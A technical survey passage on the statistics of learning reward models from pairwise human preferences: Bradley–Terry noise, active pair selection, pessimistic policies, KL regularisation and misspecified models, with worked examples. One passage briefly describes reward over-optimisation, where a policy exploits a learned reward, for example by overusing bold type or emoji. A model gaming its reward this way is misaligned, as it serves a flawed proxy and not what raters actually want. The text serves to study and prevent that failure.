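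Knowing the order of outcomes isn't always enough to make decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a gamble that yields a reward of r or −10 with equal probability. Error-free comparisons show that winning is better than getting nothing, and that getting nothing is better than losing. But the gamble is worth taking only if r exceeds 10, and the comparisons don't determine whether it does. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that error-free comparisons, unlike most of the data sources they study, are not sufficient for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

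### Why noise can help

Noise of a known form makes up for what error-free labels leave out. Let θ*=(0.7,0.3), and suppose raters compare pairs with x=(0.8,0.2) and pairs with x=(0.2,0.8). The first option is better on both features in every pair. An error-free rater would always choose it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 65.0% of the first kind of comparison and 59.4% of the second. Inverting the logistic function turns these frequencies into reward gaps of 0.62 and 0.38, and solving

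0.8a + 0.2b = 0.62 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.38

gives a=0.7 and b=0.3. About 830 comparisons of each kind determine the first weight with a standard error of 0.1, even without using the fact that the weights sum to 1.

The frequencies show how large each gap is, so noisy labels also reveal the scale of the reward. Ge and colleagues conclude that a highly structured noise model adds information to each comparison, contrary to the intuition that noise only makes learning harder. The same effect was already known from filling in a matrix using yes-or-no observations of some of its entries. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) notes that this problem can be unsolvable without noise but solvable with suitable noise, which acts as a "dither".

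Noise only helps to estimate what error-free labels would not reveal, such as the scale of the reward or the weights in the example above. By contrast, under the Gaussian design of Hsu and Mazumdar, reducing the noise always makes the direction easier to estimate.

### How much depends on knowing the link

The size of a gap is only as reliable as the link function that converts frequencies into gaps. If the better option wins 94% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 2.75, while a model in which 10% of answers are random and the rest follow Bradley–Terry gives 4.5, though both agree on which option is better.

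*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a 2026 paper on choosing the best of several answers, argues that if rewards can only be learned through comparisons, it isn't clear that they mean anything beyond how they rank answers. The paper therefore measures a reward model by its errors in pairwise win rates instead of its squared error.

However, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that if all pairs share the same link, even an unknown one, sufficiently varied comparisons determine the reward up to a positive factor and a constant for each prompt. This is because reward gaps add. If answer A is better than B by g, and B is better than C by h, then A is better than C by g+h. A wrong link that turns each gap g into m(g) is therefore consistent with the data only if m(g+h)=m(g)+m(h). If this holds for enough values of g and h, an increasing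 function m must be a straight line through zero, so the data determine the link up to scale. Kallus doesn't need the scale of the reward, because it has no effect when training a policy that may differ from the original by up to a fixed amount.

The argument fails if the link's scale varies from pair to pair. In Xing's model, the log odds of a label are the reward gap multiplied by β, where β measures how well raters notice the relevant difference. Only the product affects the labels, so even unlimited labels can't separate the two factors. If β can take any positive value for each pair, every reward function that puts the compared options in the right order fits the data equally well, so noisy comparisons, like error-free ones, reveal only that order.

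This also weakens the argument that misranking near-ties loses little reward. A 51% win rate means a reward gap of 0.04 if β=1, but a gap of 4 if β=0.01. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the options are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. A developer who treats every even split as a harmless tie would overlook the second case. The developer can't tell the two cases apart by collecting more labels of the same kind, but might by giving raters more time or better information, if that moves the win rate away from 50%.

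## How much does choosing the pairs help?

The error bounds so far take the compared pairs as given. Ge and colleagues also consider a learner that sees each answer before deciding which pair to ask about next. As before, their weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

### Binary search with an error-free rater

With two features, θ*=(a,1−a) and only a is unknown. To find out whether a exceeds some number c, the learner asks about a pair with x=(1−c,−c), because the reward gap is then a(1−c)−(1−a)c = a−c. If the rater never errs, a value of c in the middle of the remaining interval halves it. For θ*=(0.7,0.3), the search begins like this:

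| c | x | Reward gap | Remaining interval for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5,−0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | (0.25,−0.75) | −0.05 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | (0.375,−0.625) | 0.075 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | (0.3125,−0.6875) | 0.0125 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

The midpoint of the last interval gives the estimate (0.719,0.281), with a Euclidean error of 0.027. Seven answers always bring the error below 0.01.

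With d features, the algorithm searches along d−1 perpendicular axes in turn, until the remaining candidate weights fit into a box whose centre is within ε of every point in the box. This takes on the order of d·log(√d/ε) comparisons, such as 72 with ten features and ε=0.01. Randomly drawn Gaussian pairs need on the order of d/ε comparisons, even if the labels contain no errors. Choosing the pairs also avoids the earlier impossibility result, in which one option in every pair was better on all features, so the answers gave no information about the weights.

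### The cost of noise

As the search approaches θ*, the two options in each query become nearly tied. In the last row of the table, a Bradley–Terry rater would pick the better option only 50.3% of the time. For noisy raters, Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each query many times and take the majority answer. If the vote is too close to decide the answer, they stop searching along that axis.

The smallest gap that the vote has to resolve is about ε/√d, at which the better option wins with probability p₀ ≈ ½+ε/(4√d). A reliable majority takes on the order of 1/(p₀−½)² repetitions, or 16d/ε², times a logarithm. Since there are about d·log(√d/ε) different queries, the total is of order

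d²/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors.

The published figures are lower. The proof of the theorem multiplies the repetitions by the number of queries, but the stated bound omits this factor. A corollary for the Bradley–Terry model correctly concludes that the total is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but its proof gives an order of √d/ε because it omits both the subtraction of ½ and the square.

Ge and colleagues then claim a large advantage over passive learning, whose rate they give as (d+log(1/δ))/ε. That rate is for the squared error, but their proofs for chosen pairs bound the distance itself. For a distance of ε, the passive rate is (d+log(1/δ))/ε², provided the pairs cover all directions well. The corrected bound for chosen pairs is worse by a factor of d and some logarithms, so the claimed advantage disappears.

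The difference is large. For ten features, ε=0.1 and 95% confidence, the algorithm calls for up to 45 queries, each repeated about 390,000 times, or up to 17.6 million comparisons. If every feature differs randomly by +1 or −1 between the two options, fewer than 10,000 random comparisons are enough. The algorithm's short difference vectors explain part of the gap, but random pairs with vectors of length 1 would still need only about 73,000 comparisons.

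The majority vote also discards most of the information in the answers. If the link function is known, 390,000 repetitions of a single query determine its reward gap to within about 0.003, so one repeated query per axis would be enough, without a search. But voting requires only a lower limit on how often the better option wins at one particular gap, not the whole function.

Both algorithms also require options with specific features. The fourth query above, for example, needs two options whose features differ by exactly (0.3125,−0.6875). If the features are a linear function of something the developer controls, linear programming can find such options. Otherwise, Ge and colleagues suggest approximate numerical methods, but they acknowledge that finding suitable options is a challenge with language models. An arbitrary list of 2,048 network activations may not correspond to any sensible text.

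### Choosing the least-covered pair from a pool

More often, developers start with a pool of existing pairs and choose which ones to send to raters. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, propose to pick the pair whose difference vector the earlier comparisons cover least. In the practical version of their method, APO, let A be the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs labelled so far, plus a small ridge term. The next pair is the one with the largest value of

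xᵀA⁻¹x,

which is roughly proportional to the variance of its predicted reward gap.

In the earlier pool, 99 of every 100 pairs have x=(1,1) and the other has x=(1,0). After 100 random comparisons in these proportions, another pair with x=(1,1) scores 0.01 and another with x=(1,0) scores 1, so the rule selects a pair with x=(1,0).

One can also choose all the pairs at once. A D-optimal design sets the share of comparisons each pair receives to maximise the determinant of the data covariance Σ. A larger determinant means a smaller volume for the confidence region around the estimate. In the example, if a share p of the comparisons have x=(1,1), the determinant is p(1−p). It is 0.0099 for random pairs and at most 0.25, at p=½. With θ*=(2,−1), this equal split needs about 300 comparisons to estimate the weight on length as precisely as 10,000 random ones.

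Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the D-optimal design also minimises the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x in the pool, and that this minimum is d. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the theorem to rankings of several answers. They also show that some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different questions, however large the pool is.

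The theorem implies a bound on the error in the predicted gap of any pair in the pool. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this error is at most √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) times the Σ-error. The first factor is at most √d under the optimal design, and the Σ-error is of order √(d/n), so the largest error is of order d/√n.

The same argument indicates how much the choice of pairs can help. For the worst-covered pair, the optimal design lowers the number of comparisons that the bound requires by a factor of

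(largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x with random pairs)/d.

In the example, this factor is 100/2 = 50. In a pool of 10,000 pairs with ten Gaussian features, the largest value is typically about 36, so the factor is less than 4. The benefit therefore depends mainly on how unevenly the pool covers the feature space. For options with separate parameters, the D-optimal design is the complete comparison graph.

### What the theorems guarantee

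Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of the prompts have pairs with x=(1,0), and the remaining prompt's pair also tests the second feature. If the random sample misses that prompt and every label favours the better answer, the estimate gets the rare pair wrong. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 comparisons, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the policy then loses 11.5 units of reward on the missed prompt. The theorem is only about the loss on the worst prompt, and the loss averaged over all prompts is about 0.0001.

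For APO, they prove that the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(γn), where γ is the curvature constant. This ignores logarithms and powers of the bound on θ*. They believe the factor 1/√γ is unavoidable because the loss is measured in reward, not win probability.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose all pairs before collecting any labels, which is how developers usually work with raters. With d features, n comparisons, and feature and parameter vectors of length at most 1, their method's loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√n, up to logarithms. They prove that every selection rule has a loss of at least 0.0017·d/√n on some problem, so choosing pairs based on earlier labels can't improve the worst-case dependence on d and n, except perhaps by logarithmic factors. The constants in the two bounds are too far apart to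 set a labeling budget. With 20 features, the upper bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only after more than 800 million comparisons.

The guarantee also requires the whole pool to be available from the start. If prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary picks the candidate answers, Scheid and colleagues show that no selection rule can make the worst loss shrink to zero.

### Why curvature favours near-ties

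The designs above consider only the difference vectors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Hessian also weights each comparison by F(1−F), which is largest for near-ties. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore maximises the determinant of the weighted matrix, and notes that unweighted designs are not guaranteed to be optimal. Its method also chooses which rater to ask.

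Suppose the pool contains three kinds of pairs and θ*=(2,−1). The D-optimal shares are:

| x | Reward gap | F(1−F) | Share, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0 | 0.25 | ½ | ½ |
| (1,−2) | 4 | 0.018 | ½ | 0 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 0.105 | 0 | ½ |

The unweighted design uses the two longest vectors. The weighted design drops the pair in which one answer is both more helpful and much shorter, since nearly everyone would prefer that answer. The unweighted design needs about 22% more comparisons to reach the same determinant.

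A near-tie between two almost identical answers is still useless, because x is then close to zero. The best pairs differ a lot in their features but little in their reward. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes the same trade-off between exploring the feature space and avoiding trivial comparisons. If only one direction matters and x can have any length, the most informative gap is not zero but about 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time. (The self-updating sampler of Chen and colleagues also avoids lopsided pairs, by giving the policy an opponent of similar quality.)

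The weights depend on the unknown θ*, so the developer has to use the current estimate and update it between batches. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) points out that when all options are tied, the weights are equal and make no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their unweighted design with a more adaptive one and found that the extra adaptivity didn't help for pairs. This is plausible if the gaps are small, since the weights differ by a factor of at most 2.4 for gaps of up to 2.

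### Stopping once the order is clear

If the goal is only to order every pair in the pool correctly, further labels for a pair are useless once its order is clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore query the pair with the largest value of

(width of the confidence interval for the gap) − |estimated gap|,

where the width is measured from the centre to one end. This value is negative when the interval lies entirely on one side of zero.

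Their example has d pairs, each testing a different feature. One pair has a gap of ε and all others have a gap of 1. A rule based only on coverage spreads its comparisons almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons, while their rule needs on the order of d+1/ε², both up to logarithms. With ten pairs and ε=0.1, a majority vote with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 comparisons for the close pair and about 10 for each of the others. The total is about 1,200, compared with 11,000 if every pair gets as many as the close one.

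Zhao and Jun analyse a second algorithm that works in rounds. For gaps of at most R, the leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a factor of 1/(8γ) of a lower bound, apart from logarithms. This factor is about 7 for R=4 and 2,750 for R=10. The algorithm collects all its labels a second time before computing the final estimate, because the confidence bound requires pairs that don't depend on the labels. The simpler rule above skips this step, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. In the example with separate features, using a separate bound for each pair would fix this but add another logarithm.

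Settling every near-tie may not be worthwhile. In the example, the pair with a gap of 0.1 takes over 90% of the comparisons, although ranking it wrongly would lose only 0.1 units of reward.

### Different rules choose opposite pairs

Two further rules come from experiments with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues attach 100 small networks to one reward model and choose the pair on which the networks' predicted win probabilities vary most. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues test a rule that first picks the prompts with the most unpredictable answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap.

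The table applies each rule to two pairs. The predicted gap is 0 with a standard error of 0.5 for the first pair, and 4 with a standard error of 1 for the second.

| Rule | Score, gap 0 ± 0.5 | Score, gap 4 ± 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gap (coverage) | 0.25 | 1 | lopsided pair |
| Variance times F(1−F) (weighted D-optimal) | 0.063 | 0.018 | near-tie |
| Variance of the win probability (Asghari and colleagues) | 0.014 | 0.001 | near-tie |
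| Two standard errors minus the gap (Zhao and Jun) | 1 | −2 | near-tie |
| Size of the gap (Oh and colleagues) | 0 | 4 | lopsided pair |

An experiment with one of these rules therefore says little about the others.

### How many labels the experiments saved

The largest reported savings are:

| Experiment | Baseline | Labels, baseline | Labels, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, Nectar questions | APO | 500 rankings | 150 rankings |
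| Mukherjee and colleagues, Anthropic questions | random choice, APO and one other design | 1,000 | 300 |
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | random choice | 2,000 | 250 |
| Asghari and colleagues, 200,000 varied prompts | training on a fixed data set | 200,000 | under 20,000 |

None of these experiments used new labels from people. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to real preferences and then generated labels from it, so the labels fit the assumed model exactly. Das and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label the film reviews. In their second experiment, on dialogues from Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless answers, APO again produced a more accurate reward model than random choice. But Das and colleagues had built that pool from easy and hard pairs in fixed proportions to show why selection matters.

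Only part of the tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues comes from choosing the pairs. Their method also updates the policy and the reward model after every batch, while the baseline collects all its answers from the original policy. A fairer comparison is with a version that updates in the same way but picks two of each prompt's 16 answers at random. That version also did much better than the baseline, though worse than the full method. The paper's forecast of a thousandfold saving at one million labels comes from extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data.

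Zhao and Jun used the existing human labels in the Anthropic data set and trained a linear reward on frozen features. Over 50 runs, their rule gave more accurate reward models than random choice and four other selection rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little. Always picking the pair with the smallest predicted gap started slowly and caught up later. When the reward models were used to choose the best of eight new answers, their rule's advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

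These methods suit frozen features because the Hessian then has a simple form. If training also changes the network, the designs rely on a local approximation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the quality of this approximation has not been fully studied.

The clearest negative result comes from a setting of this kind. Oh and colleagues used DPO to train four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own answers, with several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. Training on selected pairs did not consistently give a higher win rate than training on random pairs. Selection did prevent some failures in Gemma-2B. With one judge, training on random pairs lowered this model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, while training on selected pairs hardly changed it.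 The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

They suggest that a policy's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Another possible reason selection didn't help is that their rule tends to select pairs with large predicted gaps, which add little curvature to the loss. Selection also made each training cycle about 20 times as long. That could be acceptable if the labels came from expensive experts and selection reduced the number needed, but it didn't reduce that number in these experiments.

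## Does an accurate reward estimate give a good policy?

A small Σ-error means θ̂ predicts reward gaps well for pairs like those in the data. But training a policy on θ̂ favours the answers with the highest estimated reward, which may be unlike any the raters saw. Where the data include few similar answers, some estimates will be much too high, and training shifts the policy towards those answers.

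The simplest such policy is the greedy one, which always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward. Its regret is the average true reward that it loses compared with the best policy. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the answers that policy π gives, π* the best policy and π̂ the greedy one. The greedy policy's estimated reward is at least as high as that of π*, so θ̂·(φ_π*−φ_π̂) ≤ 0 and

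regret = θ*·(φ_π*−φ_π̂) ≤ (θ*−θ̂)·(φ_π*−φ_π̂).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right side by the Σ-error times √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z = φ_π*−φ_π̂. The second factor is large if few comparisons tested the direction z. Nobody knows in advance which answers the greedy policy will pick, so a guarantee for it needs data that cover every answer it might pick.

### A greedy policy that never improves

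Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which the greedy policy fails no matter how many comparisons raters make. It has one prompt with four possible answers, and θ*=(−1,0.1,0.9). Of the n comparisons, n−1 are between answers 1 and 2, and only one is between answers 2 and 3.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if answer 2 beats answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1,0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
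| 2 | (1,0,0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The n−1 comparisons have x=(0,1,0) and determine the second weight precisely. Only the single comparison gives information about the first weight. The true reward gap in that comparison is −1, so the worse answer wins with probability 1/(1+e), or about 0.27. If it does, the estimated first weight rises as far as the bounded set allows. That set contains the weight vectors whose entries sum to zero and whose length is at most 2. The third feature is zero for every answer, so its weight only helps to make the sum zero. The last column gives the resulting estimates for large n. With these estimates, the greedy policy picks answer 1, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of answer 4.

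The expected regret is therefore at least about 0.27 for every n. The theorem gives only 0.1 because its proof also requires, unnecessarily, that the labels on the other pair be roughly balanced. The Σ-error still shrinks as usual, since the error of 2.36 in the first weight adds only 2.36/√n to it, or 0.024 for n=10,000.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar failure in 2022. As they trained a policy against a learned reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. They called this over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues see it as the same failure of maximum likelihood, although a reward model can also lead to a bad policy for other reasons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions a typical symptom, a policy that overuses bold type or emoji because they raise the learned reward.

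### Scoring each policy by its worst case

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism. They first build a confidence set, which contains every allowed θ whose distance from θ̂, measured with Σ+λI in place of Σ, is at most b. The radius b is the error bound of their lemma, so the set contains θ* with probability at least 1−δ. They then score each policy by the lowest reward that any member of the set gives it. Ignoring the bound on the length of θ, this score is

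θ̂·(φ_π−v) − b·√((φ_π−v)ᵀ(Σ+λI)⁻¹(φ_π−v)),

where v is a fixed reference vector, for now zero. The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is a penalty for directions that the data cover badly. The pessimistic policy is the one with the highest score.

In the four-answer problem, the explicit error bound gives b≈13/√n with 95% probability. For n=40,000 and the misleading label, the scores are:

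| Answer | Estimated reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 13.1 | −11.7 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 13.1 | −11.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The penalty on answers 1 and 2 is about 13 for every n, because only one comparison tests the first weight, however large the data set is. The penalty on answer 4 shrinks like 1/√n. With fewer than about 17,000 comparisons, the pessimistic policy would usually pick answer 3, which loses only 0.1 in reward.

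The general guarantee follows from splitting the regret into three parts. Let J(π) be the true value θ*·(φ_π−v) and Ĵ(π) the pessimistic score, and let π̂ now be the pessimistic policy. Then

regret = [J(π*)−Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*)−Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂)−J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The third is at most zero if θ* lies in the confidence set, since a worst case can't exceed the truth. In the first, θ* and the worst member of the set both lie within b of θ̂, so

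regret ≤ 2bΛ, with Λ = √((φ_π*−v)ᵀ(Σ+λI)⁻¹(φ_π*−v)).

Λ is the coverage coefficient. Ignoring λ, the regret is at most of order Λ√(d/(γ²n)). This bound no longer depends on which answers the learned policy picks, so the data need to cover only the answers of the best policy, π*. In the example, Λ is close to 1. If the data don't cover π*, the same proof works with any other policy in its place, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

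### Choosing the reference vector

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the purpose of v with two answers whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison between them has x=±(0,1), so Σ is zero in the direction of the first feature. With v=0 and λ=0.01, the coverage coefficient of the first answer is about 10, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. But both answers have the same first feature, so its weight doesn't affect which is better. With v=(1,0), the coefficient is at most 1.

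Subtracting v leaves the greedy policy unchanged, but it changes the penalties and so can change the pessimistic choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. This rule fails in their four-answer problem. Answer 2 appears in every comparison, so v would be (1,0,0). Answers 3 and 4 differ from v in the first feature, and the penalty of 13 rules them out even if the single comparison gives the correct result. The pessimistic policy then always picks answer 1 or 2 and has a regret of at least 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Λ is about √n for this choice of v. The best policy should differ from v only in well-tested directions, so finding a good v requires some idea of the best policy.

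### Can another method do better?

Zhu and colleagues prove that the dependence on Λ, d and n is optimal. For d above 6, Λ of at least 2 and n of at least order dΛ², every method has a regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage coefficient at most Λ. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three answers each. Answer 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than answer 2, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve answer 1, which is too few to reveal which is better. The lower bound doesn't contain γ, so it doesn't show how the regret must grow with the reward range.

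The four-answer problem was also used to check the convergence of the Σ-error. In that simulation, the greedy policy's regret did not vanish, while the pessimistic policy's regret fell towards zero. At n=500, the standard error of the second weight is still 0.09, nearly as large as the weight's true value of 0.1. Most of the improvement must therefore come from avoiding answers 1 and 2 rather than from distinguishing answer 4 from answer 3.

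### When regret falls exponentially

Chen and Tan (2026), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a much faster rate for a method without pessimism. To estimate the reward gap between two answers, their algorithm, RL-LOW, writes the answers' difference vector as a weighted sum of the difference vectors of compared pairs. It then converts each compared pair's win rate into log odds and adds these up with the same weights. Since many sets of weights may work, it uses the one with the smallest variance bound.

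The regret depends on a hardness H. In the notation used here, H is the largest value of

xᵀΣ⁻¹x / g²

over all prompts and all answers other than the best, where x is the difference vector between the best answer and the other one, and g is the reward gap between them. A problem is hard if an answer is almost as good as the best one or if the data barely test the difference. For large enough n, the regret is at most exp(−n/(cH)), where c depends only on the bound on the rewards. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor on all problems.

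This seems to contradict the lower bound of order √(d/n), but the two results fix different things. The exponential rate holds for one problem as n grows. The lower bound allows the problem to become harder as n grows. Suppose raters compare the same two answers n times and the policy follows the majority. The regret is the gap times the probability that the majority is wrong:

| Comparisons | Regret, gap 0.4 (H=6.25) | Regret, gap 0.04 (H=625) | Regret, worst gap for that n |
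|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.0009 | 0.003 |

In the first two columns, regret falls exponentially once n is well above H. The worst gap is always about 1.5/√n. At that size the order is still in real doubt and a mistake still matters, so the last column shrinks only like 1/√n. Chen and Tan also prove a bound of order 1/√n for RL-LOW, which holds for every n.

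RL-LOW doesn't need pessimism because the theorem keeps each pair's share of the comparisons fixed as n grows. In the four-answer problem, the pair that tests the first weight gets 1/n of the comparisons, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponent stays constant. If that pair had received 1% of the comparisons, the greedy policy would eventually succeed too. Some coverage is still necessary. Chen and Tan show that if the difference between two answers to a prompt is not a combination of the difference vectors of the compared pairs, no algorithm's regret can go to zero on every such problem.

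The exponential rate is of little use for chatbots because H is a maximum over all prompts. One near-tie among millions of prompts can determine the exponent, even though a mistake on that prompt loses almost no reward. RL-LOW also needs many labels per pair. With only one label, the observed win rate is 0 or 1, and after the algorithm limits extreme values, every estimated gap is either the largest or the smallest one allowed.

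### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers rarely train a purely greedy policy. In RLHF they usually maximise

average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before preference training and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty, which InstructGPT's training used, as a practical form of pessimism, because their confidence set is hard to construct for a neural network.

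The penalty also changes how fast the regret shrinks. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(reward/β). A small error in the estimated rewards shifts these probabilities slightly, whereas it may make a greedy policy switch to a different answer. Since the objective is flat near its maximum, the regularised regret (the shortfall in the penalised objective) grows with the square of the error. For example, if two answers are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, and β=0.1, halving the estimated gap from 0.04 to 0.02 reduces the regularised regret from about 0.002 to about 0.0005.

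The squared error shrinks like d/n, so the regularised regret shrinks like d/(βn) when the data cover the relevant answers. Reaching a regularised regret of ε then takes on the order of d/(βε) comparisons, not d/ε². For β=0.1 and ε=0.01, this is ten times fewer, ignoring constants. Zhao, Ye and colleagues were the first to prove such a rate for RLHF. They collect data in two stages, first from π_ref and then from a policy trained on the first batch. For a fixed reward range, this takes about

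max(D²/β², 1/(βε))·log N

comparisons, where log N is roughly d for linear rewards and D is a coverage coefficient for the worst-covered answer. Poor coverage increases the minimum amount of data but doesn't multiply the cost of further accuracy.

With a fixed data set, coverage does multiply the number of comparisons needed. Since the penalty keeps the policy near π_ref, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of π_ref. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the penalty with pessimistic reward estimates and requires coverage only for the best regularised policy. The regularised regret is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error, averaged over a policy somewhere between the learned one and the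 best one. If the estimate never exceeds the true reward, moving towards the learned policy takes probability away from the answers with the largest errors. The average is therefore highest under the best policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

They also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient, here the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best regularised policy to its probability under π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β=1 and about 22,000 for β=0.1. Because the ratio is bounded, a method can work without pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a rate of 1/n for policies that use the estimated reward without adjustment, but the bound includes a factor of exp(1/β). The same trade-off appears in problems with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline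 Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a method without explicit pessimism whose sample requirement is proportional to 1/ε, and then uses pessimism to remove an exponential factor.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a rate of 1/n with neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient when the KL penalty is replaced by the χ² divergence or another penalty that rises steeply enough. Neither is needed because such a penalty keeps the policy away from answers that π_ref rarely gives. In their simulations, changing π_ref affected the regret under the KL penalty but, for large samples, hardly affected it under the χ² penalty. They extend their results from ratings to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

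All these results for fixed data sets assume that π_ref also generated the data. The four-answer problem breaks this assumption if π_ref gives all four answers equal probability. With β=1, the misleading label still causes a regularised regret of about 0.60, however often raters compare answers 1 and 2.

### When the penalty stops helping

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the penalty β must be for the faster rate. The learner sees n noisy ratings of single answers, there are S prompts with A possible answers each, and the coverage coefficient is C. The regularised regret is of order SAC/(βn) if β is above about √(SAC/n), and of order √(SAC/n) if β is below that. The paper's lower bounds match both rates up to logarithmic factors.

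*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) finds the same two regimes in problems with many steps, where the learner knows the rewards but not how its actions change the situation. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(ε·max(ε,β)), so the penalty reduces it only if the target accuracy ε is smaller than β.

The faster rate also applies only to the penalised objective. Liu points out that if the penalty is used only to find the highest-reward policy, β has to shrink along with ε, and the rate goes back to 1/ε². For single answers, suppose π_ref gives A answers equal probability. The best regularised policy then loses up to β·log A in reward relative to the best answer, and estimation error adds about d/(βn) to that loss. The sum is smallest at β=√(d/(n·log A)), where it equals 2√(d·log A/n), so the error again shrinks only like √(d/n).

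Nika and colleagues find this trade-off for DPO when they measure regret in true reward without the penalty. Their bound for DPO is of order

β·KL(π*‖π_ref) + d_P/(βn),

where d_P is the number of policy features. If π_ref gives the best answer 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6, so with β=0.1 the first term is 0.46 and no amount of data reduces it. Choosing β=√(d_P/n) makes both terms shrink like √(d_P/n). For RLHF with d_R reward features, the second term is √(d_R/n) for any β, so a small enough β gives a bound of the same form. Which method has the better guarantee then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs fewer features, and on how well the data cover each set of features.

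## What if the noise model or the linear reward is wrong?

As the number of comparisons grows, the negative log-likelihood approaches the population loss, which is its expected value over pairs and labels. If the assumed model is correct, the true parameter θ* minimises this loss. If the model is wrong, a different parameter θ† usually minimises it, and the maximum likelihood estimator converges to θ†.

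Suppose the first option of a pair wins with probability p and the model predicts q. The expected loss on this pair is −p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q). Subtracting the part that doesn't depend on the model leaves the KL divergence between two coin flips,

KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)),

which is zero if q=p and positive otherwise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* uses this to show that Bradley–Terry training looks for the allowed reward whose win probabilities are nearest to the true ones. "Nearest" means the smallest average KL divergence over the compared pairs, so pairs that raters compare often count for more.

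### Flipped labels and wrong links

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a faulty interface flips 10% of their labels at random. When the true reward gap is 3, the better option would win 95.3% of comparisons without the flips. With them, it wins 0.9×0.953 + 0.1×0.047, or 86.2%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.83 under the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the gap the model ends up fitting when all comparisons are of the same pair. The last column assumes Thurstone noise and no flips.

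| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% of labels flipped | Fitted gap, Thurstone noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 3.76 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 6.61 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 15.1 |

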